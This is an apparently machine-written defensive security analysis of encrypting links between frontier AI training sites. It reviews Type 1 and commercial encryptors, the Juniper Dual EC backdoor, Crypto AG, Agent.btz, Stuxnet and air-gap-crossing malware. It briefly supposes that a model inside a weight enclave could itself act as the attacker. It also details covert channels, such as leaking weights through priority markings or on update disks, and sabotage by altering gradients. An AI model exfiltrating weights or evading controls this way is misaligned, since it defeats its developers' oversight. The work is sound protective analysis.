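SIPRNet (the Secret Internet Protocol Router Network) carries data classified up to Secret. According to the Defense Information Systems Agency's fact sheet *Network Services (NS)*, it is the Pentagon's largest interoperable network for command and control. JWICS (the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System) carries Top Secret data and sensitive compartmented information, which is intelligence that even people with a Top Secret clearance may see only if they are approved for that particular subject.

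The Pentagon does not own all the lines involved. DISA's *Defense Information System Network Connection Process Guide* (2023) defines the wider defence network as a mixture of owned and leased telecoms systems. Encryption at each site's boundary protects secrets on the leased parts. Older Pentagon guidance on STIG Viewer, a site that republishes military security rules, tells engineers to use NSA-approved methods, such as Type 1 encryptors, whenever classified data crosses a network cleared for a lower classification level.

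People often call SIPRNet and JWICS air-gapped, but only in the looser sense of the term, because their encryptors connect them to carriers' lines.

### From the protected side to the line and back

Engineers call the side of an encryptor that handles readable data red, and the side that faces the carrier black. With an encryptor that works on internet packets, a message between two sites travels like this:

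1. A computer at site A sends a packet addressed to a computer at site B. The local router passes it to the encryptor's red port.
2. The encryptor looks up which device guards site B and selects the key that the two share.
3. It encrypts the entire packet, including the original addresses, and adds an authentication tag. It then wraps the result in a new packet addressed to the other encryptor.
4. The new packet leaves through the black port and crosses the carrier's network. The carrier's routers see the addresses of the two encryptors but not those of the computers behind them.
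5. Site B's encryptor checks the tag and discards the packet if it is wrong. Otherwise it decrypts the packet and sends the original out of its red port.

The carrier never holds a key, so a group like Salt Typhoon could take over every router on the route and still have only encrypted packets.

At training speeds, even a small exception to this separation can leak a lot of data. Ordinary IPsec equipment usually copies a six-bit priority marking, unencrypted, from the original packet to the new one so that the carrier's routers can prioritize urgent traffic. The example run sends about 22 million packets a second. Malware at one site that controlled the marking could use it to send 133 Mbit/s to anyone watching the line, enough to leak the whole model in about 33 hours without breaking any encryption. Operators who know about this leak can easily prevent it by having the encryptor write the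 same marking on every packet.

The government has separate specifications for encryptors that work on internet packets (HAIPE) and those that work on Ethernet frames (EDE). In a sponsored article in Breaking Defense (2022), Dave Kornbau, an engineer at the manufacturer General Dynamics, compared HAIPE to IPsec and EDE to MACsec. He recommended EDE for the fast core of a network and HAIPE for slower connections at its edge. Fast training links would have to use EDE devices, because the fastest HAIPE encryptor handles only 10 Gbit/s, according to General Dynamics Mission Systems' *TACLANE-10G (KG-175X) Encryptor*.

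### Keys, custody and permission to connect

Type 1 devices normally get their keys through the NSA's Key Management Infrastructure. According to General Dynamics Mission Systems' *TACLANE E-Series High Speed Encryption Solutions*, the company's fast Ethernet TACLANE models can receive keys over the network or use pre-placed keys, which staff load in advance. Pre-placed keys are the government's version of couriered keys and carry the same risk of theft. Insiders have sold such keys to foreign states.

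The government also controls the devices. Most Type 1 encryptors are accountable items, so a named custodian has to know where each one is, who has handled it and whether anyone has opened it. Defense Advancement's *High Assurance Internet Protocol Encryptor Receives NSA Certification* describes one of the models with lighter rules, meant for places where troops might have to leave it behind. That model protects data only up to Secret, and sending a compressed 0.5 TB update from the example run at its speed of 100 Mbit/s would take 11 hours.

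A private contractor needs a security clearance, a government sponsor and a contract that requires the connection to get access to SIPRNet, according to the Defense Security Service's *NISP SIPRNet Circuit Approval Process* (2016). The agency, since renamed, also had to authorise the contractor's own systems for classified work. Intelligence Community News' *DISA modernizes SIPRNet delivery* reported that the organisation that wants the connection pays for it, including the encryption at both ends.

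This means an outsider can refuse a site that isn't secure enough. The draft SL5 standard instead has the company's own security chief approve its facilities. That person would have to be willing to halt a training run worth hundreds of millions of dollars because, say, an encryptor had arrived with a broken seal.

### Two commercial layers instead of one government device

Type 1 devices are expensive to develop and awkward to handle, so the NSA also runs a programme called Commercial Solutions for Classified. It lets agencies protect classified data with commercial products if they combine the products according to NSA-approved designs, called capability packages.

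One of these packages covers links between sites. According to NSA's *Capability Packages*, it connects networks "operating at the same security level" across an untrusted network, through two nested and independent encrypted tunnels. Each tunnel can use IPsec or MACsec. The short stretch of network between the inner and outer devices, called gray, carries data with one layer of encryption.

The integrator Sigma Defense describes the "Rule of Two" as two completely independent layers of encryption, each from a different accredited vendor. The NSA's designs also give each layer its own administration computers and its own source of the digital certificates that devices use to identify each other. An attacker who steals an administrator's login for the outer device therefore cannot use it to reconfigure the inner one.

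Thiergart and colleagues adopt the requirement for different manufacturers, but their rule on encryptors does not mention separate administrators. A company that let one team manage both devices from the same computer would comply with the rule but lose much of the rule's benefit.

The NSA's package is for connecting two networks at the same classification level, provided the encryption is good enough. The draft is stricter because it bans direct links between weight enclaves, even though they hold the same kind of secret.

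A rough calculation shows how much a shared flaw reduces the benefit of extra layers. Suppose that each device has a probability p of containing a flaw of its own that the attacker can exploit, and that there is a separate probability s of a flaw that all the devices share, such as a weakness in a common key exchange. With n devices in a row:

probability that the attacker gets through = s + (1 − s) × pⁿ

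This example uses invented values of 5% for p and 1% for s, since nobody outside an intelligence agency could estimate the real ones well. The probability of failure would be 6.0% for one device, 1.2% for two and 1.0% for three. Without any shared flaw, it would be only 0.25% for two devices. A third encryptor would therefore add very little, and a company would do better to spend the money on making the first two less alike. Longer chains of encryptors are unlikely to settle the draft's open question about long-distance links.

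The NSA presumably has better estimates, since every capability package comes with a classified risk assessment (FedTech, 2021). An AI company can buy similar products and copy the published design, but without that assessment it would not know which attacks the NSA worried about or what risk the agency accepted.

### Type 1 certification and FIPS 140-3

The draft's minimum for encryptors, FIPS 140-3 Level 3, differs from Type 1 certification in who does the testing and how much it covers.

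| | FIPS 140-3 Level 3 | Type 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | accredited laboratories test; US and Canadian agencies validate | the NSA |
| What they examine | the cryptographic module, including its algorithms, key handling and resistance to tampering | the whole device, including radio and electrical leakage, behaviour when parts fail, manufacture and delivery |
| Requirements | public | largely classified |
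| Buyers | anyone | the US government, its contractors and approved allies |
| Use with classified data | only within an approved design | on its own, up to the certified level |

FIPS 140-3 levels range from Level 1, for basic software, to Level 4, for hardened modules that withstand environmental attacks such as extreme temperatures, according to SecureW2's *FIPS 140-3 Explained*. The manufacturer pays a laboratory to test the module. NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security then review the results and publish a certificate, according to the compliance company Secureframe. Kingston, which sells encrypted drives, says testing includes a review of the source code, and that the final certificate can take up to 18 months because of a backlog.

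The delay is a problem when someone discovers a flaw in a module. A certificate covers a particular version, so a manufacturer that fixes the flaw may have to submit the new version for validation. Until that version is validated, the company using the module must choose between a validated version that attackers know how to break and a repaired one without a valid certificate. Against an OC5 attacker it should install the repaired version, but a strict reading of the draft would forbid this.

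The NSA sets the requirements for Type 1 devices and decides whether each device meets them. It has spent decades attacking other countries' encryption equipment, so it knows better than a commercial laboratory what a capable state would try. But outsiders cannot check its work, so they have to take the certificate on trust.

Type 1 devices from different manufacturers are also less independent than they look. General Dynamics Mission Systems explains that the NSA enforces a common specification so that Ethernet encryptors from different manufacturers work together. Two such devices in a row would probably share a protocol and may well share a source of keys. In the formula above, Type 1 certification should make p smaller, but two Type 1 devices could have a larger s than a Type 1 device paired with a commercial one.

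### Whether an AI company can buy Type 1 devices

Manufacturers' announcements are mostly consistent with the draft's description of Type 1 encryptors as being for the government and its contractors. When the NSA certified a 10 Gbit/s model, General Dynamics (2015) announced that US government organisations could order it. But Shephard Media's *KG-350 encryptor Type-1 certified* reported that certification allowed Raytheon to sell its KG-350 to "government, military and commercial customers". The commercial customers are probably contractors doing classified work, since a Type 1 encryptor is of little use without keys from the NSA or permission to generate them.

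An AI company with no government work is therefore unlikely to get these devices. A company that supplies a model to the Pentagon might get them for that contract, but it would need an agency to separately sponsor the link it uses to train its next commercial model. The government could sponsor that link, and would have good reason to if it regarded the theft of a frontier model as a national security matter.

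Such help would make the company dependent on the NSA for keys, and perhaps for repairs. Some developers, and certainly some of their foreign customers, might not want a US intelligence agency to be able to read the traffic. To prevent this, the company could place a commercial encryptor, with keys it generates itself, on the protected side of the Type 1 device. Reading an update would then require both the NSA's keys and the company's. The two devices would also come from different suppliers, as the draft requires.

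### How fast the certified devices are

Speeds for these products can mislead, because some manufacturers add the traffic in both directions together. For example, Viasat's *KG-142 Ethernet Data Encryptor (EDE-CIS)* lists the KG-142, which can protect Top Secret data, at 200 Gbit/s "aggregate", meaning 100 Gbit/s each way. ASDNews' *ViaSat Delivers 1st NSA-Certified Type 1 100 Gbps Ethernet Encryptor* (2017) reported its certification using the 100 Gbit/s figure.

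General Dynamics has developed a faster encryptor, which handles 400 Gbit/s, under an NSA contract (General Dynamics, 2022). Its thin chassis holds up to two removable modules, for a total of 800 Gbit/s each way, or 200 Gbit/s with the slower 100 Gbit/s modules.

It is less clear how many of the fastest encryptors are in use. General Dynamics Mission Systems announced in *TACLANE ES-10 High Speed Ethernet Encryptor KG185A* (2023) that the NSA had certified the 10 Gbit/s model, and that the 100 and 400 Gbit/s models would "soon follow". The company's *TACLANE Network Encryption* page now describes an NSA-certified family of encryptors with speeds of up to 800 Gbit/s and beyond. However, the company's training course for operators covers only the 10 and 100 Gbit/s models, so the 400 Gbit/s model may still be rare.

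### Counting encryptors for the example run

A link faster than one device needs several lanes in parallel, each with its own encryptors. With two devices in series at both ends, every lane takes four:

number of devices = 4 × (link speed / device speed, rounded up)

| Device speed each way | Lanes for 1.6 Tbit/s | Devices for 1.6 Tbit/s | Devices for 16 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Gbit/s | 16 | 64 | 4 |
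| 200 Gbit/s | 8 | 32 | 4 |
| 400 Gbit/s | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| 800 Gbit/s | 2 | 8 | 4 |

These are minimum figures. Encryption adds about 1% to the traffic, enough to exceed the lanes' capacity at 1.6 Tbit/s. At 2.4 Tbit/s, which leaves time to compute the first gradients, the number of 200 Gbit/s devices rises from 32 to 52.

The requirement for two suppliers makes the slower supplier's devices the bottleneck. If a company used General Dynamics' 800 Gbit/s chassis for one layer and the KG-142 for the other, each site would need 2 chassis and 16 KG-142s, for a total of 36 devices across both sites. Replacing the KG-142s with commercial 400 Gbit/s encryptors would reduce the total to 12.

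More devices also mean more failures. If each works 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, all 32 are working at once only about 97% of the time. At least one lane would be down for a total of 11 days a year. The run could continue if the software can spread the traffic over the remaining lanes. With seven of the eight lanes working, a 2 TB exchange would take 11.4 seconds instead of 10. A spare lane would avoid this slowdown. Viasat advertises 99.999% uptime for the KG-142 in systems with one spare device.

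If the sites used DiLoCo and synchronised every 100 steps, staff could X-ray each of the four devices before installing it, keep it under constant guard and account for every visit to it, which would be much harder with 64 devices. If the sites also used 4-bit updates, the 10 Gbit/s model certified in 2023 would be fast enough.

That would also be closer to what the government is known to do. ExecutiveGov reported that DISA had raised SIPRNet's capacity from 1 to 10 Gbit/s. Faster encryptors exist because some agencies need them, presumably to connect their own data centres, so some classified links may have far more capacity. But the public precedent is for links at about the speed DiLoCo needs, far below the 1.6 Tbit/s of a synchronous run.

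### How much the precedent proves

There is no public record of anyone reading SIPRNet or JWICS traffic by breaking the encryption of a Type 1 device. This is weaker evidence of security than it sounds, because a state that broke the encryption would try hard to hide it. Britain, for example, kept its wartime reading of Germany's Enigma traffic from the public until the 1970s.

The NSA's behaviour is better evidence. It has some of the world's best codebreakers and a good view of what rival agencies can do, and it still allows the country's most sensitive intelligence to cross leased lines behind these devices. It would hardly do so if it thought the encryption was easy to break. But the government has to reach embassies, bases and ships all over the world, and even a somewhat risky link may be better than none. An AI company can avoid the risk by training at a single site, if it can get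 enough power there.

A single failure could also do the company more harm. An attacker who decrypted one checkpoint transfer would have the whole model, whereas an hour of decrypted SIPRNet traffic would yield only an hour of messages, many of which would soon be out of date. The company could reduce this risk by carrying all checkpoints on disks instead of sending them over the link.

Most known breaches of classified networks have come from the protected side. The worm Agent.btz, for example, spread to classified US military computers on removable drives. Encryptors don't prevent such breaches, because they encrypt whatever arrives at the red port, whether it is an update or a stolen copy of the weights. The precedent therefore supports trusting the line, but not removing the outbound cap.

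The government also has ways of deterring and catching insiders that a company lacks. It investigates people before giving them access, can prosecute them for espionage, and has counterintelligence agencies that watch for foreign recruiters. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private vetting can ever be enough for SL5. But a company would have far fewer people to vet. SIPRNet has a huge number of users and connection points, whereas a training link has two ends and carries a few predictable kinds of traffic. A few dozen people might be enough to manage its encryptors and keys, and a company could watch a group that small very closely.

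## Crypto AG, Juniper and other compromised encryption equipment

Spies have often read encrypted messages without breaking a good cipher. They have secretly owned the manufacturer, changed a number in a device's software, bought keys from an insider, and opened equipment on its way to the customer. Any of these methods could work against an encryptor on a training link, and some could get past two encryptors in a row.

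### Crypto AG: a rigged design

The Swiss company Crypto AG sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020) used a leaked CIA history to show that the CIA and West Germany's intelligence service, the BND, had secretly agreed to buy the company in 1970 for about $5.75 million. A Liechtenstein law firm hid their ownership. The two agencies rigged the machines' algorithms so that they could easily decrypt customers' messages. The BND left the operation in the early 1990s, and the CIA continued it until 2018.

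The weakness was in the design of Crypto AG's machines, so guarding the keys perfectly did not make customers any safer. At times in the 1980s, about 40% of the foreign government messages that NSA codebreakers decoded had been encrypted on these machines.

Some customers had good reason to be suspicious. In 1986, President Reagan cited messages between Libya and its East Berlin embassy, which made it clear that the United States had read them. Iran knew that Libya used Crypto machines, and in 1992 it arrested a Crypto salesman, who didn't know the equipment was rigged. But the full story became public only when journalists obtained the CIA history, 50 years after the purchase.

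Crypto AG never supplied Swiss authorities with weak devices, according to *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), an inquiry by the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, the parliamentary committee that oversees Swiss intelligence. The authorities could test what they bought and even influence its design. However, another company did sell them insecure devices, some of which went to the intelligence services. Having a second supplier therefore did not guarantee safety, and being able to examine the equipment mattered more. The committee considered this ability inseparable from knowing how to break other people's encryption, a skill few AI companies are likely to have.

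### Juniper: a changed constant in the firmware

In December 2015, the American manufacturer Juniper Networks announced that an internal code review had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS, the software on its NetScreen devices. These devices combined a firewall with encrypted links between sites. Intruders had altered the software's random-number generator.

Encryptors need unpredictable numbers to make keys. ScreenOS used a generator called Dual EC, which the NSA had designed and NIST had standardised. It has two public points on an elliptic curve, P and Q, and a secret number s, its internal state. In slightly simplified form, each round works like this:

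output = s × Q

next state = s × P

Someone who sees only the output cannot feasibly work out s. But whoever chose the points may know a number d for which P = d × Q. That person can multiply the output by d:

d × (s × Q) = s × (d × Q) = s × P

The result is the next state, which reveals every later "random" number, including the secrets that the device uses to agree on keys.

Juniper said it had two safeguards: it used its own Q instead of the standard one, and it passed the output through another generator before using it. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, examined dozens of ScreenOS versions and found that the other generator never ran in the default configuration. Two parts of the program shared a loop counter, and one always set it to a value that made the other skip its work. Juniper introduced this mistake in 2008. In 2012 the intruders replaced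 Juniper's Q with their own, and the company distributed the altered software in official releases for more than three years.

Testing the generator's output could not have revealed the change, because the output looked just as random as before. An accredited laboratory had also certified ScreenOS under FIPS without noticing that the other generator never ran. The draft SL5 standard relies on the same kind of certification, though under a newer version, FIPS 140-3.

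Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021) reported that the Pentagon had made Dual EC a condition of some contracts, and that Juniper's engineers knew researchers suspected a backdoor. The article attributed the tampering to APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government. Juniper had noticed breaches of its network in 2012 and 2014 but took them for thefts of trade secrets.

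The older key-exchange protocol, IKEv1, mixes a pre-shared key into the session key, so a strong pre-shared key still protected the traffic. The original version of IKEv2 uses the pre-shared key only to prove identity, so even a strong one did not protect the traffic. A later extension to IKEv2 can also mix in the key. A company that sends keys by courier must therefore check that its devices mix them into the session key.

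### John Walker: keys from an insider

In October 1967, US Navy warrant officer John Walker walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington with the next month's settings for an American encryption machine. He later recruited a friend, his brother and his son, and the ring operated for nearly 18 years (USNI News, *The Navy's Biggest Betrayal*, 2014). *Ultra and the Walker Case* (Smith, 1997) cites a KGB defector who said the keys had let the Soviets decipher over a million messages. Smith thought the ciphers were probably sound.

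Walker claimed to have supplied mostly old keys, which the Navy guarded less closely than current ones. Few commentators believed him, but old keys would be especially useful against a training run. Many naval messages lose their tactical value within months, whereas an attacker who had recorded every encrypted update could use last month's keys to rebuild much of the current model. A company should therefore erase each key as soon as both sites have finished with it.

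The Navy's security checks did not expose the ring. Walker's ex-wife went to the FBI in November 1984, and the agent who interviewed her thought the report needed no follow-up. A supervisor came across it a month later during a routine check of inactive files.

Naval analysts had noticed that the Soviets knew too much, but investigators usually blamed careless talk. Smith suggests that the NSA may have been biased against the idea that the encryption or its procedures had failed, because it had approved both. An AI company could make the same mistake if it asked the team that designed its encryption to investigate a suspected leak.

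### Equipment opened in transit

The NSA's internal newsletter *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010) describes how staff intercepted shipments of servers and routers, installed implants, repackaged the devices and sent them on. In one case, the implant contacted the NSA after several months.

These interceptions became public in May 2014. Cisco, a major manufacturer of network equipment, responded by shipping some equipment to decoy addresses, according to Schneier on Security's *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception* (2015). It is not publicly known how long the programme lasted. Cisco reviewed the allegations and found that they named no specific products or implant techniques, so it had little information to help it find altered devices.

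Guarding encryptors from the factory to the site would not protect an AI company from an implant that was already inside when the company collected them. The Hacker News' *China-Made ZBT Routers Ship With Two Implants Giving Unauthenticated Attackers Root Access* (2026) reports on routers whose original firmware let outsiders take full control without logging in.

An implant also needs a way to communicate. On a training link, an implant in the outer encryptor would have the easiest route out, because that device connects directly to the carrier's network. But if the inner encryptor is sound, the implant would have access only to data that the inner one has already encrypted.

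### Recent intrusions through devices at the network's edge

State hackers now often break into firewalls and routers that are already in use, which face the outside world and handle sensitive traffic. In July 2026, the United States and its allies warned that Russian attacks on poorly configured and vulnerable network devices were increasing, as Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *US and security allies warn Russian attacks on critical infrastructure*.

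CyberScoop's *US, UK agencies warn hackers were hiding on Cisco firewalls* describes an intrusion, disclosed in April 2026, into a US federal agency's Cisco firewall. The attackers gained access to the device's passwords and encryption keys, then installed a backdoor called Firestarter. The backdoor remained after the agency applied Cisco's September 2025 security patches, and the attackers used it to return in March 2026, nearly six months after the original breach. CISA (2026) confirmed that Firestarter can survive patches and reboots, and Cisco (2026) acknowledged that the persistence mechanism carried over to the patched software.

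Secure Boot, which checks a device's software as it starts, offers some protection. Infosecurity Magazine's *ArcaneDoor Threat Actor Resurfaces in Continued Attacks Against Cisco Firewalls* reported that Cisco had seen no changes to the boot firmware of models with this feature. But the Firestarter backdoor later used another method to persist on models with Secure Boot. CISA found Firestarter by noticing suspicious connections, so a company should also watch an encryptor's traffic from a separate device.

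*Cisco SD-WAN Zero-Day Exploitation Tied to Volt Typhoon's 'Silent Train' Network* (Kovacs, 2026) describes another attack, in which malware stole keys from Cisco's SD-WAN products. Companies use these products to connect their offices, which is much the same job an encryptor does on a training link. The malware's infrastructure overlapped with that of Volt Typhoon, a suspected Chinese state group.

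### What AI changes for encryptor firmware

AI models are making software flaws easier to exploit. Because of Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability, Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations in April 2026, to help them secure their software. In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found that the ability to exploit flaws had jumped to about seven months ahead of the trend. It was less sure of the practical gain in finding them.

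An attacker can buy a commercial encryptor, copy its firmware and have AI models search it for flaws for as long as necessary. The manufacturer can do the same before the device goes on sale, and also has the source code. A well-run manufacturer may therefore benefit more from these models than the attacker does, at least for new products. Devices already in use are harder to protect, because when a manufacturer publishes a patch, attackers can compare the old and new firmware to find the flaw, and models shorten the time they need to exploit it.

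But a company that installs every update immediately could install a malicious one, as Juniper's customers did. With two encryptors in a row, it could update them on different days and inspect each update first. If one update proved malicious, the other layer would still protect the traffic.

AI review could also have helped with part of the Juniper case. Several experienced researchers missed the shared loop counter even though they knew the random-number code probably had a bug. A model that carefully traced the program might have caught it. The altered Q was harder to spot because it was a large number that looked no stranger than the original, so a reviewer would have needed a trusted record of the correct value.

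### Testing the two-supplier rule

The earlier example used invented figures: a 5% chance of a usable flaw in each encryptor and a 1% chance of a shared cause. With those figures, the shared cause accounts for four fifths of the risk. Varying them shows which improvements matter most.

| Chance of a flaw in each device | Chance of a shared cause | Chance that both layers fail |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | 0.25% |
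| 5% | 1% | 1.25% |
| 2.5% | 1% | 1.06% |
| 5% | 0.1% | 0.35% |
| 10% | 1% | 1.99% |

Making the shared cause a tenth as likely would reduce the risk by 72%, while halving each device's own flaws would barely reduce it. If AI made usable flaws twice as common, the risk would rise by more than half.

The two layers also don't have to fail at the same time, because an attacker who has recorded the traffic could remove the outer layer this year and the inner one next year. This works with predictable keys, as in the Juniper case, or with stolen old keys, as in the Walker case. Taking over a device, however, mainly exposes traffic that passes through it afterwards. For flaws that expose recordings, the 5% therefore has to cover the whole period in which the weights are valuable.

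Shared causes are easy to find, and the cases above supply several of them:

- Chips: few companies make the specialised chips that fast encryptors need, so two brands may contain the same part.
- Libraries: RSA Security made Dual EC the default in a software package that it licensed to other companies. According to a Reuters report that Bloomberg cites, the NSA paid it $10 million in the deal. Two manufacturers that used the package could have had the same weakness.
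- Standards: Microsoft and Cisco also included Dual EC in products, though neither made it the default. A manufacturer that follows a flawed standard perfectly still gets the flaw.
- Administrators: The Hacker News' *China-Linked Fire Ant Hijacks Cisco Routers to Steal Credentials* (2026) describes hackers who took over both routers and the servers that handle administrators' logins. If one login server covers both encryptors, the attacker may need to compromise only that server.
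- Key systems: Jerry Whitworth, the friend whom Walker recruited, supplied material on five different encryption systems, including some of their keys. Different machines gave little protection when one insider had access to the keys for several.

Hidden ownership is another risk, as Crypto AG showed. Two manufacturers with different names may be controlled by the same intelligence service, and an ordinary customer would struggle to find out.

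### Simpler devices and separate teams

A training link has two fixed ends, so its encryptors need far fewer features than an office firewall. The attackers in the Firestarter case got in through flaws in the firewall's web service for remote users, which a training link doesn't need. A company could choose devices without such features and let staff change settings only in person. A slower link, such as the 4 Gbit/s that DiLoCo with 4-bit updates needs in the example run, could also let manufacturers use simpler hardware that customers can examine more thoroughly.

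A company can also check much of an encryptor's work without trusting its manufacturer. AES-GCM always gives the same output for the same key, packet number and data, so a separate computer running an independent program could encrypt a sample of the same packets and compare its output with the encryptor's bit for bit. This would catch a weakened cipher or data hidden in those packets, but not a bad random-number generator, because random numbers have no correct value to compare against. The company can avoid relying on that generator by making its own keys, using XOR to combine random numbers from several unrelated sources. The resulting keys are unpredictable if even one source is good and independent of the others.

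Formal verification goes further than testing because engineers prove mathematically that the code meets an exact specification for every possible input. An attempt to prove that ScreenOS passed all random output through the other generator would have failed and exposed the mistake. But a correctly verified implementation of Dual EC would still contain the backdoor, because the weakness is in the specification. Proofs also usually assume that the chip works as documented.

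A company can deal with the Walker problem by giving each encryption layer its own staff. If it also separates the two layers' administration and keys, as the NSA's commercial designs do, no single employee can decrypt both.

### Encryption from accelerator to accelerator

The AI chips, or accelerators, could also encrypt the updates. Each chip would encrypt its slice of the gradients, and only its counterpart at the other site would decrypt it. The draft SL5 standard already requires such encryption within an enclave, and this would extend it to the long-distance link.

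The encryption speed should be manageable because the work is spread over many chips. If each site had 10,000 chips, each chip would encrypt only 160 Mbit/s of the 1.6 Tbit/s total.

Accelerators would help more than a third line encryptor if their hardware, software, administrators and keys were different from those of the first two. In the best case, if they had the same 5% chance of a flaw and no cause of flaws in common with the encryptors, they would reduce the 1.25% to about 0.06%. In practice they would probably share some risks, such as the same public-key algorithms. The chip manufacturer's security would also matter more, because a thief who stole the key it uses to vouch for its chips might be able to impersonate a chip.

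The method limits how engineers can arrange the training. The chips have to compress updates before encrypting them, since encrypted data doesn't compress. If DiLoCo's outer optimiser runs on ordinary servers, the chips must expose the updates to those servers. A device at the site's boundary couldn't read outgoing data, so it could no longer check that the data is really an update. The receiving chips would have to check instead, after the data had left the site.

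### What a compromised site defeats

Encrypting the link, even directly between accelerators, does not protect against an attacker who controls the training software at either end. That software could send malicious updates, or send the weights in place of an update. An accomplice could then take the weights out of whichever site had weaker controls on what leaves it.

A second site gives the attacker another target. If each site independently had a 5% chance of such a compromise, the chance that at least one was compromised would be 9.75%. The second site would then add 4.75 percentage points of risk, almost four times the 1.25% risk from the two encryptors on the link.

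## Agent.btz, Stuxnet and later breaches of isolated networks

An air gap should make a site much harder to compromise, and the draft SL5 standard falls back on physical media if no long-distance link proves safe enough. But states have been breaching isolated networks for about 20 years, mostly through the removable drives that staff use to carry data across the gap.

### Agent.btz on the Pentagon's classified networks

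In October 2008, NSA analysts noticed strange signals coming from inside SIPRNet, the US military's Secret-level network. A worm called Agent.btz was sending them to request instructions (Nakashima, 2011, *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response*). The worm had come in on a thumb drive and had also infected JWICS, the top-secret network.

William Lynn, then US deputy defence secretary, gave the first official account in *Defending a New Domain* (Lynn, 2010). He wrote that a foreign intelligence agency had put Agent.btz on a drive that someone plugged into a military laptop in the Middle East. He later said that this person was moving data from the unclassified network to the classified one. Officials told Nakashima that someone had probably picked up the worm at an internet café in Afghanistan. Investigators collected thousands of drives but never found the first infected one.

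Agent.btz spread easily because every drive used in an infected computer picked up a copy. Getting data out was much harder. Officials found no evidence that the worm contacted its controllers or sent them any documents. *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* (Shachtman, 2010) notes that the two networks were barely connected to the internet.

Cleaning up Agent.btz took nearly 14 months, and the Pentagon banned thumb drives from November 2008 to February 2010. For over a month, the general in charge of Strategic Command could not find out how many computers were on the network. Some of the people involved doubted that a spy agency was responsible, partly because Agent.btz was a variant of a worm that the security company Symantec had rated a very low risk. If they were right, the case is even more embarrassing for the defenders, because ordinary malware got into top-secret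 networks more or less by accident.

### Stuxnet at Natanz

The Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz, whose control systems had no internet connection. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, which have never officially acknowledged it. The worm could spread on USB drives through a Windows flaw that ran its code as soon as someone viewed the drive's contents. Researchers traced early infections to Iranian companies that worked with industrial equipment, so a contractor may have unknowingly carried it into the plant.

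Once inside, Stuxnet looked for a particular arrangement of Siemens controllers. It changed the speed of the centrifuges while showing the operators normal readings recorded earlier. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges around the beginning of 2010, and outside analysts think Stuxnet broke many of them. A small Belarusian security company discovered the worm that June, after a customer in Iran complained that computers kept restarting.

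The attackers had written the target and the method into the code, so the sabotage needed no outside commands and no data had to leave the plant. Malware could attack a training run in the same way, by recognising the training program and making small changes to the gradients. A cap on outbound data would not stop this, because the malware would not need to send any. Staff might also blame a slightly worse model on bad luck or poor settings, much as Iranian engineers could blame faulty centrifuges.

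### GoldenJackal's shuttle of USB drives

The espionage group GoldenJackal used drives for two-way communication. ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024) describes attacks on a South Asian embassy in Belarus, first detected in 2019, and on a government organisation in an EU country between May 2022 and March 2024. ESET, a Slovak security company, pieced together how the embassy attack worked:

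1. A USB drive picks up malware from an internet-connected computer that the attackers have already compromised.
2. Someone plugs the drive into an isolated computer and opens what looks like a folder. This installs the malware, which saves information about the computer on the drive.
3. When the drive returns to the connected computer, the malware sends this information to the attackers, who reply with more programs.
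4. The next time the drive goes into the isolated computer, those programs run without anyone clicking on them.

The drives probably carried stolen files out too. ESET found the component that uploaded files from a drive to the attackers, but not the one that must have copied them from the isolated computer onto the drive. It never learned how the attackers got into the first connected computer. ESET did not attribute the group to a state, though a phrase in the code suggests that some of the developers speak Russian.

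ESET found the newer tools in May 2022 and only later connected them to the 2019 attack. The embassy's staff had unknowingly carried the attackers' messages on drives. This method works only if drives go back and forth, so it would fail if staff used each drive in one direction and then destroyed it. One-way hardware similarly restricts a cable to carrying data in one direction. Training sites, however, have to both send and receive data.

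### The 17 toolkits in ESET's survey

ESET (2021) compared the 17 then publicly known malware toolkits that could communicate across an air gap. They spanned about 15 years, and four came to light in the first half of 2020. All of them ran on Windows and used USB drives to carry data. More than three quarters relied on malicious shortcut files or on the Windows feature that starts a program automatically when someone inserts a drive. GoldenJackal's two toolkits bring the total to at least 19.

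Most of the 17 worked through a compromised computer on the connected side, so the attackers could operate them entirely remotely. A few apparently needed a collaborator to prepare the drive, plug it in and bring it back. Vetting and guards can help against a collaborator, but not against an honest employee with an infected drive.

ESET recommends dealing with these familiar methods before more exotic ones. The advice is sensible, but the survey includes only attacks that someone discovered. Security companies find much of their malware through automatic reports from their products, and isolated computers do not send any. Several of the toolkits had operated for years before anyone exposed them. Hardware implants, like those the NSA installed in intercepted shipments, would probably not appear in such a survey.

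Linux, which AI training clusters usually run, also offers little protection, even though every toolkit targeted Windows. An OC5 attacker can write malware for Linux, and the staff who prepare drives for a cluster may well use Windows laptops.

### Code in, commands in and terabytes out

The three cases differ in how much the attackers managed to get across the gap.

| | Code in | Commands in | Data out |
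|---|---|---|---|
| Agent.btz | yes, on a thumb drive | none known | no evidence of any |
| Stuxnet | yes, probably on a removable drive | not needed | not needed |
| GoldenJackal | yes, on USB drives | yes, on the same drives | probably, on the same drives |

Getting code in is the easiest of the three, because staff bring in files as part of their work. Getting commands in requires crossing the air gap repeatedly, and about half of the 17 toolkits ESET studied were not built to do it. They carried out fixed tasks, such as copying certain kinds of files, and the attackers could not change those instructions once the malware was inside.

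A weight enclave may lose some of this protection because it contains a capable AI model. Ordinary malware can do only what its developers foresaw, but malware in an enclave might use the model to work out what to do next, or the model itself could be the attacker.

Model weights are much larger than the documents spies usually want, which rules out many hidden channels but not removable drives. A 2 TB portable solid-state drive fills in about 33 minutes at 1 GB per second. In most isolated networks, guards could treat any large drive leaving the building as suspicious. But if two training sites exchange updates on disks, multi-terabyte drives leave on schedule, and malware could write the weights to one of them in place of an update. The thief would still need to obtain and decrypt the disk, so security would depend heavily on the courier procedures.

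### Leakage by radio, sound, heat and power

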